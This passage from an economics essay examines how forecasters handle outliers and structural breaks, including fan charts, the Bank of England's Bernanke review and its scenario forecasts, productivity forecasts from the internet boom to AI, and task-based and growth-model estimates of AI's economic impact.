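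Lenza and Primiceri knew when the pandemic had begun, but Carriero, Clark and colleagues (2022), in *Addressing COVID-19 Outliers in BVARs with Stochastic Volatility*, wanted a model that would identify extreme months from the data. They used stochastic volatility, which lets the estimated size of the shocks change over time. Using 16 monthly US series up to April 2020, they compared forecasts of payroll growth in May. A model with constant volatility predicted −136 percent at an annual rate, or another fall of about 11 percent in one month. Its 68 percent band (the range that should contain the outcome about two times in three) widened to at least 100 points within a year.

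The model with stochastic volatility forecast payroll growth of −17.8 percent for May, and a version that also allowed for brief spikes forecast −20.1 percent. Payrolls rose that month by about 2.5 million on the first estimate, as businesses began to reopen. All the models got the direction wrong, and handling outliers better only reduced the size of the error.

The larger difference was again in the uncertainty. An ordinary stochastic-volatility model treats any rise in volatility as lasting, so after April its bands were often even wider than those of the constant-volatility model. The version with spikes treated most of April's volatility as a one-off event and gave much narrower bands. It was also modestly more accurate than the ordinary version in forecasts for 1975 to 2017, so allowing for spikes did not reduce accuracy in normal times. Carriero and colleagues also tried treating the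 extreme observations as missing. The forecasts looked sensible, but their bands were generally tight, and the model fitted the pandemic period far worse than one that estimated the volatility.

All these methods assume that the pandemic was noise and that the economy would afterwards work as before. The trend-break procedure instead treats large errors as the most valuable data a forecaster has. Lenza and Primiceri noted in August 2020 that it was too early to know whether the shocks would spread through the economy in the usual way. Leaving out the extreme months was safer for forecasting employment, but a forecaster who routinely discards extreme data will also discard the first signs of a new regime. Adapting to every extreme figure is no safer, as Stevanović's model with drifting coefficients showed in 2021.

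### Fan charts

An institution can publish how unsure it is instead of improving its central forecast. From 1996 the Bank of England drew its inflation forecasts as fan charts, in which shaded bands spread out from the central path to show the range of likely outcomes. Inflation peaked at 11.1 percent in late 2022, more than 8 percentage points above the Bank's mid-2021 forecasts and far above the top of the fan charts it published then.

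A fan chart whose width is based on past errors will be too narrow if shocks become larger. As Rossi explains, a model that assumes constant volatility gives the wrong probabilities once volatility changes. After a location shift, the fan keeps its width but has the wrong centre. In the growth example, one outcome in ten falls outside a 90 percent band in normal times. After average growth falls from 2 percent to 0, about one in four does, nearly always below it.

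Alan Taylor, a member of the committee that sets UK interest rates, argues in *Central reservations* (Taylor, 2026) that fan charts at least admitted uncertainty and could show that risks were lopsided. He blames their bad reputation on their inputs, because the central forecast was sometimes wrong and the Bank mixed statistics on past errors with ad hoc judgement. Anyone can also check a fan chart afterwards by counting how often outcomes fell outside the bands.

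### The Bernanke review

In 2023 the Bank asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting in times of high uncertainty "from big shocks and structural change" (quoted in Aikman and Barwell, *The Bernanke Review*, 2024). He made 12 recommendations in April 2024, and the Bank committed to acting on all of them (Bank of England, 2024). The main ones were to drop the fan charts, put less emphasis on the central forecast, publish scenarios beside it, and replace or thoroughly rebuild the Bank's main model (investingLive, *BoE Gov. Bailey committed to acting on Bernake’s recommendations*, 2024).

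The review also warned that updating the forecast a little each quarter may delay recognition of structural change. Taylor describes how Bank staff built each forecast by adding the latest news to the previous one. Staff who work this way rarely re-examine the underlying assumptions, including the long-run averages.

Taylor gives an example of how judgement can add to forecast errors. The Bank's forecasts assumed that interest rates would follow the path implied by financial markets, which in his view was higher than anyone really expected. On that path, the models would have put inflation below the 2 percent target two or three years ahead, but the published forecasts put it at about 2 percent. This implied extra demand that the models had not predicted. The demand never appeared, and from February 2025 to February 2026 inflation was lower and unemployment higher than forecast. The adjustment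 was in effect an intercept correction, but it was chosen to reach the target instead of to match recent errors.

The new procedures might not have prevented the 2021 miss. Bernanke told MPs, in evidence published by the UK Parliament, that he doubted his recommendations would have helped much, apart from the advice to watch supply closely. The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026), produced in response to his review, supports that doubt. It attributes about half of the peak error to energy prices, which the Bank had assumed would follow market expectations, and most of the rest to other global factors. None of the alternatives it tested, including an autoregression, a VAR and a survey of outside forecasters, would have outperformed the Bank over the past decade. *Forecasting for monetary policy* likewise found the Bank's inflation forecasts accurate relative to common benchmarks.

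The evaluation doesn't explain away the forecast errors after the peak. The Bank's medium-term forecasts of inflation and wages were repeatedly too low after 2022, and its staff think price and wage setting may have changed in a lasting way. Its unemployment forecasts had been too high since 2015. An intercept correction removes errors like these, which keep the same sign for years. Matching the accuracy of an autoregression is limited reassurance here, because an autoregression's forecasts also return to the old average.

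### Scenarios in place of a forecast

The Bank's staff now propose a projection, and a majority of the committee has to agree only that it is a reasonable baseline. Previously, the forecast was meant to represent the committee's best collective judgement. Taylor says staff have also begun to build each forecast from first principles instead of adjusting the previous one, though in June 2026 he said the rebuilding of the models was unfinished.

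In February 2026 the Bank of England forecast that inflation would be at its 2 percent target in April. Conflict in the Middle East then pushed up energy prices, and inflation in April was 2.8 percent. The Bank's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026), published on 30 April, contained three scenarios and no central forecast. The only recent precedent was May 2020, when the Bank published a single illustrative scenario.

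Each scenario is a conditional forecast, which predicts what will follow if stated events happen. In Scenario A, as Reuters (2026) summarised it, oil and gas prices follow the path in futures markets, households cut their spending sharply and inflation peaks at a little over 3.5 percent at the end of 2026. The energy shock lasts longer in Scenario B. In Scenario C it is severe, near the 95th percentile implied by energy options, and wages and prices respond more strongly.

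The scenarios varied the energy shock and the response of wages and prices together, so readers could not separate the two effects. Taylor therefore showed all nine combinations of three energy paths and three strengths of response. For a given energy path, the strength of the response had little effect on inflation in the first year but much more in the second and third. A change in wage and price setting would therefore be barely visible in the data for twelve months.

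Scenarios can describe a regime that doesn't appear in past data, which none of the statistical corrections can do. But Taylor points out that staff build each one as a departure from a central case, so a mistake in that case carries over into all of them. Scenarios are also hard to score without stated probabilities. If inflation ends up near one of three published paths, nobody can say whether the forecast was good. Taylor suggests adding guidance on how likely each scenario is, partly because readers tend to assume the middle one is the forecast.

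| Method | Data needed from the new regime | Where it worked | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the latest error, or differencing | One error | UK growth, 2008–2011 | Doubles the mean squared error in calm times in the growth example; magnifies errors in the latest data |
| Last-value rule | One observation | UK unemployment, 1944–1949 | A third more mean squared error in calm times |
| Averaging recent errors | Several errors | Growth example, after four years | Slow to adapt |
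| Pooling | None, if one of the methods adapts by itself | Growth example, for moderate shifts; not among the best for UK growth | Keeps part of the bias |
| Trend-break detection | Two or three errors | UK prices, 2021–2024, mostly in hindsight | Fails at each new break; can mistake an outlier for a trend |
| Dropping extreme months | Enough to identify the months | US forecasts after mid-2020 | Understates uncertainty; may discard signs of a real change |
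| Down-weighting extreme months | The extreme months themselves | US model coefficients, 2020 | Needs an assumption about how fast volatility fades |
| Stochastic volatility with spikes | The extreme months themselves | Margins of error for US data, 2020–2021 | More complex; wrong direction for jobs in May 2020 |
| Scenarios | None | Showing the range of outcomes from the 2026 energy shock | Hard to score; inherit mistakes in the central case |

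## Official productivity forecasts from the internet boom to AI

Intercept corrections and last-value rules start from the latest figures, but productivity figures can be wrong for years. US figures were wrong in this way during the internet boom of the late 1990s, the closest precedent for AI. Professional forecasters missed the acceleration in productivity growth, and the boom was ending by the time they had fully raised their forecasts. Official forecasts now include a small gain from AI, but economists disagree about whether any of it has appeared in the data yet.

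### The American record

In the first quarter of each year, the SPF asks its panel how fast labour productivity will grow over the next ten years. Kishor's *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?* compares these forecasts with actual growth.

| Survey year | Median forecast (% a year) | Growth that followed (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 to 1998 | 1.5 | 2.1 to 2.7 |
| 2004 | 2.5 | fell to 1.3 |
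| 2023 | 1.3 | too early to say |
| 2026 | 1.8 | too early to say |

The panel kept the same forecast for seven years and did not raise it until 2000, about five years after the boom began. The 2004 forecast was too high, which is the more expensive kind of mistake for a government. If output per hour grows by 1.3 percent a year instead of the forecast 2.5 percent, it is about 11 percent lower after ten years than forecast.

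Kishor concludes that forecasters follow the recent past closely and consistently miss turning points. A constant forecast of 2 percent, roughly the American average since the Second World War, would have been closer both times. But it would have worked partly by luck, because growth happened to move from one side of that average to the other. British forecasters who kept expecting a return to the old average after 2008 were wrong for more than a decade.

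### What the data showed in 1997

In February 1997 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) reported that productivity had grown an average of 0.7 percent a year over the previous ten years. Its first estimate for 1996 was 0.8 percent. Statisticians later raised the 1996 figure to 2.7 percent, according to work by Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh that Kishor cites. The figure rose because they had better data on hours, overhauled the national accounts in 1999, and began to count software as investment.

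The SPF's forecast of 1.5 percent was about twice the growth rate in the official statistics of the day. The panel was right to think those statistics understated growth, but it underestimated by how much.

The adjustments from the previous section would have made things worse because the data available at the time were wrong. In early 1997, a forecaster whose model always predicted 1.5 percent would have compared it with a published figure of 0.8 percent. The error was −0.7 points, so an intercept correction would have lowered the forecast to 0.8 percent. With the current figure of 2.7 percent, the error is +1.2 points, and the same correction would have raised the forecast to 2.7 percent, the top of the range that followed.

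Part of the panel's forecast error comes from a change in how statisticians classify software. Before 1999, the software a firm bought counted as a running cost and added nothing to GDP. Once statisticians treated it as investment, measured output rose, and so did measured growth, because spending on software was increasing quickly. Forecasters in 1995 could not have been expected to predict this change. The same thing may happen with AI. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the US national accounts, notes that the accounts have no line for AI.

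CBO relied on the same statistics. It raised its ten-year projection of annual productivity growth from 1.15 percent in 1997 to 2.7 percent in 2001, after the revised data came out. Over ten years, the higher rate would produce about 16 percent more output per hour. The fast growth lasted only about three more years after 2001.

### Would a regime-switching model have been quicker?

The economists James Kahn and Robert Rich published a method for this problem in *Tracking the New Economy* (2007). They assumed that trend productivity growth is always in one of two regimes, high or low, and estimated the probability of each from the data. If the two growth rates were 1.5 and 3 percent and the estimated probability of each regime were 50 percent, the estimate of the trend would be 2.25 percent. It would rise towards 3 percent as evidence for the high regime built up.

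Kahn and Rich also used data on consumption and wages. Growth theory implies that both should grow in line with productivity in the long run, and each series has its own noise, so a change that appears in all of them is unlikely to be noise. They found that productivity data alone gave too little evidence of a switch in the 1990s. They calculated that with the other series included, the method would have detected the switch within about two years, whereas the SPF panel took about five.

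Kahn and Rich knew about the boom when they chose the method, and detecting its start doesn't show that they would have detected its end in 2004. They could also estimate the model's high growth rate from an earlier period of fast growth, the decades before 1973. A two-regime model can only predict growth rates similar to those in its sample. If AI raised trend growth to 5 percent, the model would soon put the probability of the high regime near 100 percent and keep predicting growth of about 3 percent.

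### Britain after 2008

UK productivity slowed sharply after the financial crisis, and the OBR kept forecasting a recovery that didn't come. Castle and Hendry use its forecasts as an example of a hedgehog chart. In October 2025, Thwaites and Christensen noted in *Trend setters* that the OBR had not significantly changed its view of trend productivity growth for eight years.

The OBR lowered its forecast the following month. The new path rises from 0.7 percent in 2026 to 1.0 percent in 2030, according to Moore in *OBR Cuts UK GDP And Productivity Growth Forecast*. The OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), published in October, has a similar path, from 0.7 percent in 2027 to 1.1 percent in 2031. The OBR still forecasts a rise, but a much smaller one than it used to expect.

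Thwaites and Christensen had warned that the latest productivity news was, if anything, good. In September 2026 the Office for National Statistics (ONS), the UK's statistical agency, published new estimates of hours worked. The old ones came directly from a household survey, which for several years implied that full-time employees took less holiday on average than the legal minimum. Counting holiday properly lowers hours and raises output per hour:

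| Average growth, 2010 to 2024 (% a year) | Old estimate | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Output per hour | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Output per worker | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Average hours | 0.2 | −0.3 |

On the new figures, output per hour rose by nearly 9 percent more over those 14 years than on the old ones. The OBR says its past forecasts now look less over-optimistic in some years, though the slowdown after the crisis remains. Bad data therefore explains part of the error in one of the standard examples of forecasts that ignore a location shift. A forecaster who had used a robust device to follow the old figures down to 0.4 percent would have corrected too far.

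The new figures matter much less for the public finances. Tax receipts depend on what the country produces and earns, and the ONS revised GDP and output per worker only slightly. If the OBR adopts the new figures, it will probably have to raise its forecast for output per hour and lower its forecast for hours by a similar amount. It closed its October forecast before the revision and will consider the change in the next one.

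### What official forecasts now assume about AI

CBO assumes AI will add 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Its February 2026 baseline was the first to include an allowance for AI, according to Luck, the economist whose deficit estimates appeared earlier. By 2036, this allowance adds about 1 percent to output, or a little under half a trillion dollars that year.

This gain is hard to see in CBO's growth figures because other changes offset it. In its January forecast, CBO expected AI and tax incentives to support growth in 2027 and 2028, while the fading effects of the 2025 tax law and lower immigration slowed it. It forecast growth of 1.8 percent in both years. CBO's slides show potential output growing by 2.1 percent a year up to 2030 and 1.8 percent a year after that, because productivity slows. The effects of earlier general purpose technologies grew over time, so we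 might expect AI to counter this slowdown in the 2030s, but an allowance of a tenth of a point is too small to do so.

The Trump administration expects much faster growth, 3.0 percent a year according to AEI. Officials had predicted 3 to 4 percent for 2026 alone, partly because of investment in factories and data centres (Lawder and Cowan 2026, Reuters). CBO estimates about a two-in-three chance that nominal GDP growth will average between 2.7 and 5.1 percent a year from the end of 2024 to the end of 2036. With inflation near 2 percent, that means real growth of roughly 0.7 to 3.1 percent, so the administration's 3.0 percent is just inside the top of the range.

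Some economists outside government think CBO is too cautious. Former CBO director Doug Elmendorf said in an interview carried by Columbia Gorge News that in a forecast written now, "I would put in a bigger boost from artificial intelligence." He added that faster growth would help the budget only if the government didn't spend money responding to the disruption, and he expected such spending.

CBO has also estimated how a larger productivity boost would affect debt. Its 2025 long-term projections had debt rising from about 100 percent of GDP to 156 percent by 2055. If productivity grew 0.5 points a year faster, debt would reach only 113 percent, according to The Irish Times' *Could AI help America out of its debt hole?* (2025). CBO did not give a probability for that faster growth.

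The OBR's central forecast has AI adding 0.2 points a year to productivity growth by the medium term. Without AI, trend growth in 2031 would be about 0.9 percent instead of 1.1. The OBR's *Forecasting productivity* (November 2025) explains this approach and includes alternative scenarios. Bloomberg's *AI May Help Britain’s Economy, But Not Soon Enough for Labour* (2025) reported that the OBR thought AI could add as much as 0.8 points within ten years, mostly in the second half of that period. The OBR forecasts five years ahead, so most of that gain would fall outside its forecast even if the agency were sure of it.

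The ONS has just revised growth since 2010 by 0.6 points, three times the British allowance for AI. If productivity growth in 2031 turns out 0.2 points higher than the OBR would otherwise have expected, nobody will be able to tell from the aggregate figures alone whether AI caused the difference.

IMF forecasts mainly cover the next year or two, when AI matters as a source of spending. According to the OBR's summary of the July 2026 update, the IMF judged that momentum in the technology sector had partly offset the shock from higher energy prices. The OBR, drawing on the IMF's April and July forecasts, puts world growth at 3.0 percent in 2026 and around 3 percent a year after that. In October the IMF raised its figure for 2026 to 3.1 percent. These are ordinary growth rates, with no sign of a trend break in either direction.

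The SPF panel gives a number for productivity without saying how much of it is due to AI. In the Philadelphia Fed's *First Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026), the median ten-year forecast was 1.8 percent, up from 1.6 percent a year earlier. The ten-year forecast for GDP growth stayed at 2.1 percent. Taken at face value, the panel expects the extra productivity to make up for fewer hours of work. (The two medians may come from different people, and the productivity question covers only part of the economy, so the subtraction is rough.)

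Later surveys show the same stability. The median forecast in the June 2026 Livingston Survey, another Philadelphia Fed poll, was 2.0 percent a year over ten years, unchanged from December. In the Philadelphia Fed's *Third Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026), the panel expected growth of 2.1 to 2.4 percent in each year from 2026 to 2029.

The panel raised its productivity forecast from 1.3 to 1.8 percent after measured productivity had begun growing faster, so the rise should not be read as a judgement about AI. In the first survey after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the panel lowered its forecast to 1.3 percent, and it began to raise it only a year later. This panel has always followed the recent data, and forecasters who had never heard of AI might have made much the same revision.

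| Forecast | Growth | Allowance for AI |
|---|---|---|
| CBO, February 2026 | Potential output: 2.1% a year to 2030, then 1.8% | 0.1 points a year of productivity growth |
| OBR, October 2026 | Productivity: 0.7% in 2027, rising to 1.1% in 2031 | 0.2 points a year by the medium term |
| IMF, 2026 | World output: 3.1% in 2026 | Support for demand from technology spending |
| SPF, early 2026 | Productivity: 1.8% a year over ten years | Not stated |

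Forecasters who raise their productivity forecast should also raise their interest rate forecast, since faster growth makes investment more profitable and increases the demand for funds. Kishor finds that before 2010 the SPF's productivity forecast and the real interest rate implied by its other answers moved in opposite directions, with a correlation of −0.54. Since 2011 the correlation has been 0.61, and the implied real rate has risen from 1.0 to 1.7 percent along with the latest rise in productivity. Higher rates limit how much a government with large debts can gain from AI, because it would pay more interest on its debt.

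### Has AI already raised productivity?

US labour productivity grew by about 1.3 percent a year from 2013 to 2019 and has grown by about 2.4 percent a year since 2022. If AI explains the difference, the allowances of 0.1 or 0.2 points for AI are far too small. In *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Luck argues that it doesn't.

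Luck thinks output per hour is growing faster because firms are running down surplus staff from the pandemic, an effect that lasts only a few years. Consistent with this, Luck notes that output has grown about as fast as it did before the pandemic, while growth in labour input has slowed by about 1.3 percentage points a year. Growth in capital has also slowed, which is not what we would expect if firms were replacing workers with machines. In the boom of 1995 to 2000, by contrast, output growth rose from its usual 3 percent to about 5 percent.

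The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes a measure of TFP that adjusts for how intensively firms use workers and machines. It grew by 0.07 percent over the year to the first quarter of 2026, while labour productivity grew by about 2.5 percent.

Luck also compares industries using six measures of their exposure to AI, one of them based on about two million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. None of the measures predicts which industries cut hours after 2022 or where productivity sped up. The number of surplus workers an industry had kept does predict the cuts in hours, even when he controls for each AI measure.

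The industry comparison is the strongest part of the argument, but its data end in 2024. In the UK, the share of businesses that said they used some form of AI rose from 15 percent in 2024 to 30 percent in September 2026. Luck accepts that his test can rule out only effects large enough to move whole industries by 2024.

The comparison with the 1990s is weaker because Luck sets figures for recent years, which statisticians have hardly begun to revise, beside figures for the 1990s that they revised for a decade. In February 1997, the data showed productivity growth of 0.8 percent, and anyone looking for a boom would have concluded that there wasn't one. The San Francisco Fed's figure for a single year deserves the same caution, though revisions could be downward this time.

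Luck's estimate that CBO's error could add $2.2 trillion to borrowing also looks too high. By his own rule of $300 billion for each 0.1 points, that would take an error of about 0.7 points a year. But CBO starts from a 25-year average, which three years of growth 1.1 points faster would raise by only about 0.13 points, worth about $400 billion. (This is a rough guide, since the average is weighted and measures TFP.)

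Carollo and colleagues, the Federal Reserve staff economists, agree with Luck about the present but are much more optimistic about the future. They think AI will probably have large and lasting effects on productivity. They also describe a possible problem with the statistics. Software prices have risen, perhaps partly because the products now include AI features. If statisticians count that increase as inflation when customers are getting a better product, they will understate output and productivity.

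Evidence from firms is more favourable to AI. In *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed US executives and found adoption was widespread but shallow. The executives reported productivity gains and expected larger ones, but the measured gains were smaller than they perceived. The gains came mainly from new products and higher demand, and less from cost-cutting, which may be why AI doesn't show up in Luck's data on hours.

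The Bureau of Economic Analysis paper contradicts Luck more directly. Its main model, which uses industry-level data, links AI to higher productivity and lower use of inputs. The results are less robust when the economists change their assumption about when AI became pervasive, so they are not strong evidence, though this sensitivity is unsurprising for a technology that firms have adopted so recently.

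Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’*, reports that Goldman Sachs economists found no economy-wide link but productivity gains of around 30 percent in two specific uses. Both findings can be true because a large gain on a small share of the economy's work adds little to the total. The task-based estimates in the next section rely on the same reasoning.

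The OBR looked for AI in British data by industry, on the theory that productivity should speed up first where firms produce AI and later where they use it. Its figures for output per worker run to the second quarter of 2026, more than a year beyond Luck's. Growth is in percent a year:

| Sector | 2016 to 2019 | 2022 to Q3 2024 | Q4 2024 to Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT and communications | 5.6 | 1.3 | 7.6 |
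| Professional and technical services | 1.1 | −0.8 | 3.7 |
| Finance and insurance | 2.5 | −3.9 | 0.3 |
| Hotels and restaurants | 1.1 | −3.3 | 3.2 |
| Wholesale and retail | 1.2 | −2.0 | 2.4 |

Growth at IT and communications firms rose by 6.3 percentage points between the last two periods, as the theory predicts. But growth at hotels and restaurants rose by 6.5 points, an increase few people would attribute to AI, so a general recovery probably explains much of the improvement in both. Technology and professional firms are each growing 2 to 3 points faster than before the pandemic, but so are hotels and restaurants. The OBR warns that industry figures over such short periods are volatile, and it left its forecast for TFP growth unchanged.

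### If AI investment collapses

A regime change could also lower growth. Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) describes a 30 November 2026 poll of macroeconomists by the *Financial Times* and the University of Chicago's Booth School. Asked what would cause the next recession, respondents most often chose a collapse in AI spending. But they thought the recession would probably start in 2029 or later, and their median growth forecast was close to the SPF's.

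Their forecast of growth can be reasonable even if they are right about the recession, because a collapse that is unlikely in any one year is another peso problem. In CBO's baseline, business investment grows more slowly until 2029 but still faster than potential output throughout the decade.

The biggest cloud companies plan to raise their capital spending by $500 billion above its 2026 level, equal to about 1.5 percent of US GDP. Cancelling the increase would reduce GDP by less than that, because many of the chips are imports and some of the data centres are abroad. The indirect effects could be larger. According to Econbrowser, technology firms make up between a third and a half of the value of the S&P 500, and Nvidia alone accounts for about $700 billion of corporate commitments. Forecasters using data from before 2022 have no episode that shows how losses would spread through such commitments.

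A collapse in AI investment would not necessarily mean that AI had stopped raising productivity. Investment in computers and telecoms fell sharply in 2001, but productivity kept growing quickly until about 2004. Luck points out that some of that growth came from firms cutting jobs in the recession. Even so, a forecaster who lowered their estimate of the productivity trend as soon as investment fell would have done so about three years too early.

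## How forecasts of AI's effect on growth are calculated

The allowances that CBO and the OBR make for AI, 0.1 and 0.2 percentage points a year, are near the bottom of the range of published forecasts. According to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), forecasts of the growth AI will add over the next decade run from 0.1 to 30 percentage points a year. AI has had little measurable effect on the whole economy so far, so forecasters can't estimate its future effect from past data. They work it out from assumptions, in one of two ways. Task-based estimates add up the savings on the individual tasks that AI can do, and they usually give small numbers. Growth models calculate what happens when machines replace workers and the economy reinvests the proceeds, and they can give very large ones.

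### Four numbers multiplied together

The best-known task-based estimate comes from a 2024 paper by Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT. His formula is

TFP gain = share of output from exposed tasks × share of those tasks worth automating × cost saving × labour's share of costs.

A task is exposed if AI could do it or speed it up a good deal. In Acemoglu's calculation, exposed tasks account for $20 of every $100 of output, and firms would find AI worth using for 23 percent of that, or $4.60, within ten years. Labour makes up 53.5 percent of the $4.60, or $2.46, and AI saves 27 percent of that labour cost, or 66 cents. Total factor productivity (TFP) therefore rises by 0.66 percent over the decade, about 0.07 points a year.

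Soon afterwards, Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, used the same formula with their own reading of the evidence and got 6.8 percent. According to the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, their exposed share was 3 times Acemoglu's, their share worth automating 2.2 times, their cost saving 1.5 times and their labour share 1.07 times. All four differences raise the estimate, and together they multiply it by about ten, though none is extreme on its own.

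*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar formula for the years from 2024 to 2030. The paper was published by the Anthropic Institute, part of the company that makes Claude, and some of its inputs come from records of how people use Claude. Its three scenarios have no probabilities attached, so they are conditional forecasts. The paper expresses the cost saving in logarithms, and the table gives the equivalent percentage in brackets.

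| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Modest scenario | Substantial scenario | Extreme scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI affects | 20% | 60% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those done with AI | 23% | 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Cost saving | 27% | 40% | 0.30 (26%) | 0.45 (36%) | 0.80 (55%) |
| Labour's share | 53.5% | 57% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| TFP gain | 0.66% | 6.8% | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
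| Period | 10 years | 10 years | 6 years | 6 years | 6 years |
| Average gain per year (points) | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.51 | 2.10 |

These are gains in TFP. The effect on GDP is larger because AI raises the return on capital, which leads firms to invest more. In the substantial scenario, TFP rises by only 3.1 percent, but the capital stock is 13.8 percent larger than it would be without AI and GDP is 8.3 percent higher. In the extreme scenario, GDP is 32.4 percent higher. Comparing one economist's TFP forecast with another's GDP forecast therefore exaggerates how much they disagree.

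The annual averages also hide when the scenarios diverge. In the twelve months before the start of 2030, GDP growth reaches 15.4 percent in the extreme scenario, 5.4 percent in the substantial one and 2.4 percent in the modest one. But almost all of the divergence comes after 2027, because all three scenarios start from the same measurements of AI use in mid-2026. A forecaster checking GDP for forecast errors would therefore find almost no evidence before 2028.

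### Inputs that are out of date

The exposed share and the share worth automating depend on what AI can do, so estimates of them go out of date fastest. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, note that Aghion and Bunel relied on ratings of the tasks that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, could do with extra software. Acemoglu's paper is just as old. As Karger and colleagues summarise it, he found that most exposed tasks were of low value, not yet reliably automatable, or both. "Not yet" referred to the systems of early 2024, which, unlike current ones, could not carry out long projects by themselves.

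Korinek and colleagues use more recent data, from late 2025, on the use of Claude at work to estimate that AI affects 14 percent of the economy's tasks. They give half weight to uses in which AI assists a person. Census Bureau surveys found that 18 percent of US firms used AI at that time. Those firms use it for only some of their work, so the economists assume that AI does 10 percent of the affected tasks. They start with a gain of 0.30 to 0.45 on each of those tasks.

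Multiplying these readings by a labour share of 60 percent gives a TFP gain of 0.25 to 0.38 percent by mid-2026. That is about 40 to 60 percent of the gain Acemoglu expected over a decade, after little more than two years. This gain is calculated, not measured, and the 10 percent is a judgement. Even so, his ten-year forecast now looks low.

His estimate of a 27 percent cost saving has held up better. It is close to the 26 percent in the modest scenario, which reflects field trials and the experience of leading firms. An estimate based on conversations with Claude was much higher, at about 1.6 in logarithms, or an 80 percent cut in cost. Korinek and colleagues start from only about a quarter of that gain.

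In their new scenarios, Korinek and colleagues also take the share of tasks AI will affect by 2030 from the range of ratings that Aghion and Bunel used. Even their extreme scenario therefore assumes that AI in 2030 will affect about as many tasks as raters thought feasible for GPT-4 with extra software. They leave out robots and cap the share of tasks AI can ever affect at 62.4 percent, the share of jobs that consist mainly of cognitive work.

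Aghion and Bunel used another approach that avoids task ratings. They assumed that AI would raise productivity as past technological revolutions did, which gave 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points a year. The result of this historical-analogue method depends on which episodes the forecaster picks.

### Why the formula works only for small changes

The task-based formula comes from a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. When costs fall slightly in part of the economy, total productivity rises by the saving multiplied by that part's share of spending. This is a first-order approximation because it uses the spending shares from before the change, and those shares change when AI makes some tasks far cheaper than others.

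How far they move depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily people switch from expensive tasks to cheap ones. At zero, the economy needs all tasks in fixed proportions. Cheaper architects' drawings, for example, don't reduce the bricklaying a house needs. At 2, people shift their spending strongly towards whatever has become cheaper.

Suppose AI takes over tasks that make up half of all output and cuts their cost by 80 percent. In the model that Korinek and colleagues use, output from the same resources is multiplied by

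[(1 − s) + s × c^(1−σ)]^(−1/(1−σ)),

where s is the automated share of output (0.5), c is the new cost relative to the old (0.2) and σ is the elasticity. With an elasticity of zero, a unit of output that used to cost 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 now costs 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6, so the same resources produce 1/0.6, or 1.67 times as much. (When σ is exactly 1, the expression becomes c^(−s).)

| Elasticity of substitution | Output multiplied by | Share of spending on automated tasks afterwards | Output multiplied by, if automated tasks were free |
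|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.67 | 17% | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.91 | 31% | 4 |
| 1 | 2.24 | 50% | no limit |
| 2 | 3.00 | 83% | no limit |

With percentages, as Acemoglu used them, the formula gives a gain of 0.5 × 0.8, or 40 percent, which is too low in every row. With logarithms, it gives a factor of 2.24, which is right only when the elasticity is 1. The logarithmic estimate is too high when tasks are harder to substitute, because the tasks AI can't do become a bottleneck, and too low when they are easier to substitute. A regime change could therefore make it wrong in either direction.

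These choices matter little when the forecast gain is small. With Acemoglu's inputs, the exact gain is 0.67 percent at an elasticity of zero and 0.91 percent at an elasticity of 2. Even in the extreme scenario, the formula gives 14.4 percent and the full model gives 13.4 percent. The choice of elasticity becomes decisive only when AI does a large part of the economy's work much more cheaply, which is the case we have the least evidence about.

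Korinek and colleagues set the elasticity at 0.5, a value that traces back to a study of three broad groups of occupations. Other estimates fall both below and above 1. All of these estimates are based on how firms reacted to past changes in cost. As the Lucas critique suggests, firms may react differently when AI can do most of a job instead of a few of its tasks.

### How growth models produce an explosion

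A task-based estimate gives a one-off rise in the level of output. To get lasting rapid growth, the gains have to feed on themselves. The standard growth model, named after the economist Robert Solow, shows why they normally don't:

output = technology × capital^α × labour^(1−α)

When α is 0.4, doubling the stock of machines raises output by only 32 percent, because the same number of people has to operate twice as many machines. Each new machine adds less output than the last, so investment alone can't sustain growth.

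If AI could do all the work that people do, firms could buy more workers just as they buy more machines, and α would become 1. Doubling capital would then double output, and the economy would grow indefinitely at a rate of

growth = share of output reinvested ÷ (capital ÷ annual output) − depreciation.

This rate can be low. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock is worth 3.5 years of output and loses 5 percent of its value each year. If such an economy reinvested a quarter of its output, it would grow by 25/3.5 − 5, or about 2 percent a year, roughly as fast as the US economy grows now. If the capital stock were worth only 0.7 years of output, growth would be 31 percent. Explosive growth therefore requires machines that can replace people and are very cheap relative to what they produce.

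Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), at the research group Epoch AI, describe three sources of such growth. First, the AI workforce could expand very quickly. Second, automating many tasks within a few years would raise output a lot in a short time. The third source is research. Everyone can use a new idea at once, so doubling the number of workers and machines can more than double output if some of them produce ideas. The human population grows too slowly for this to have much effect today, but an AI workforce could grow as fast as the economy could pay for it.

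We can write the condition for runaway growth with one more number. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth*, Erdil and Besiroglu took 0.32 as the return on research, from work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues on declining research productivity. If spending on research rises in step with capital, output is then proportional to

capital^(α + 0.32).

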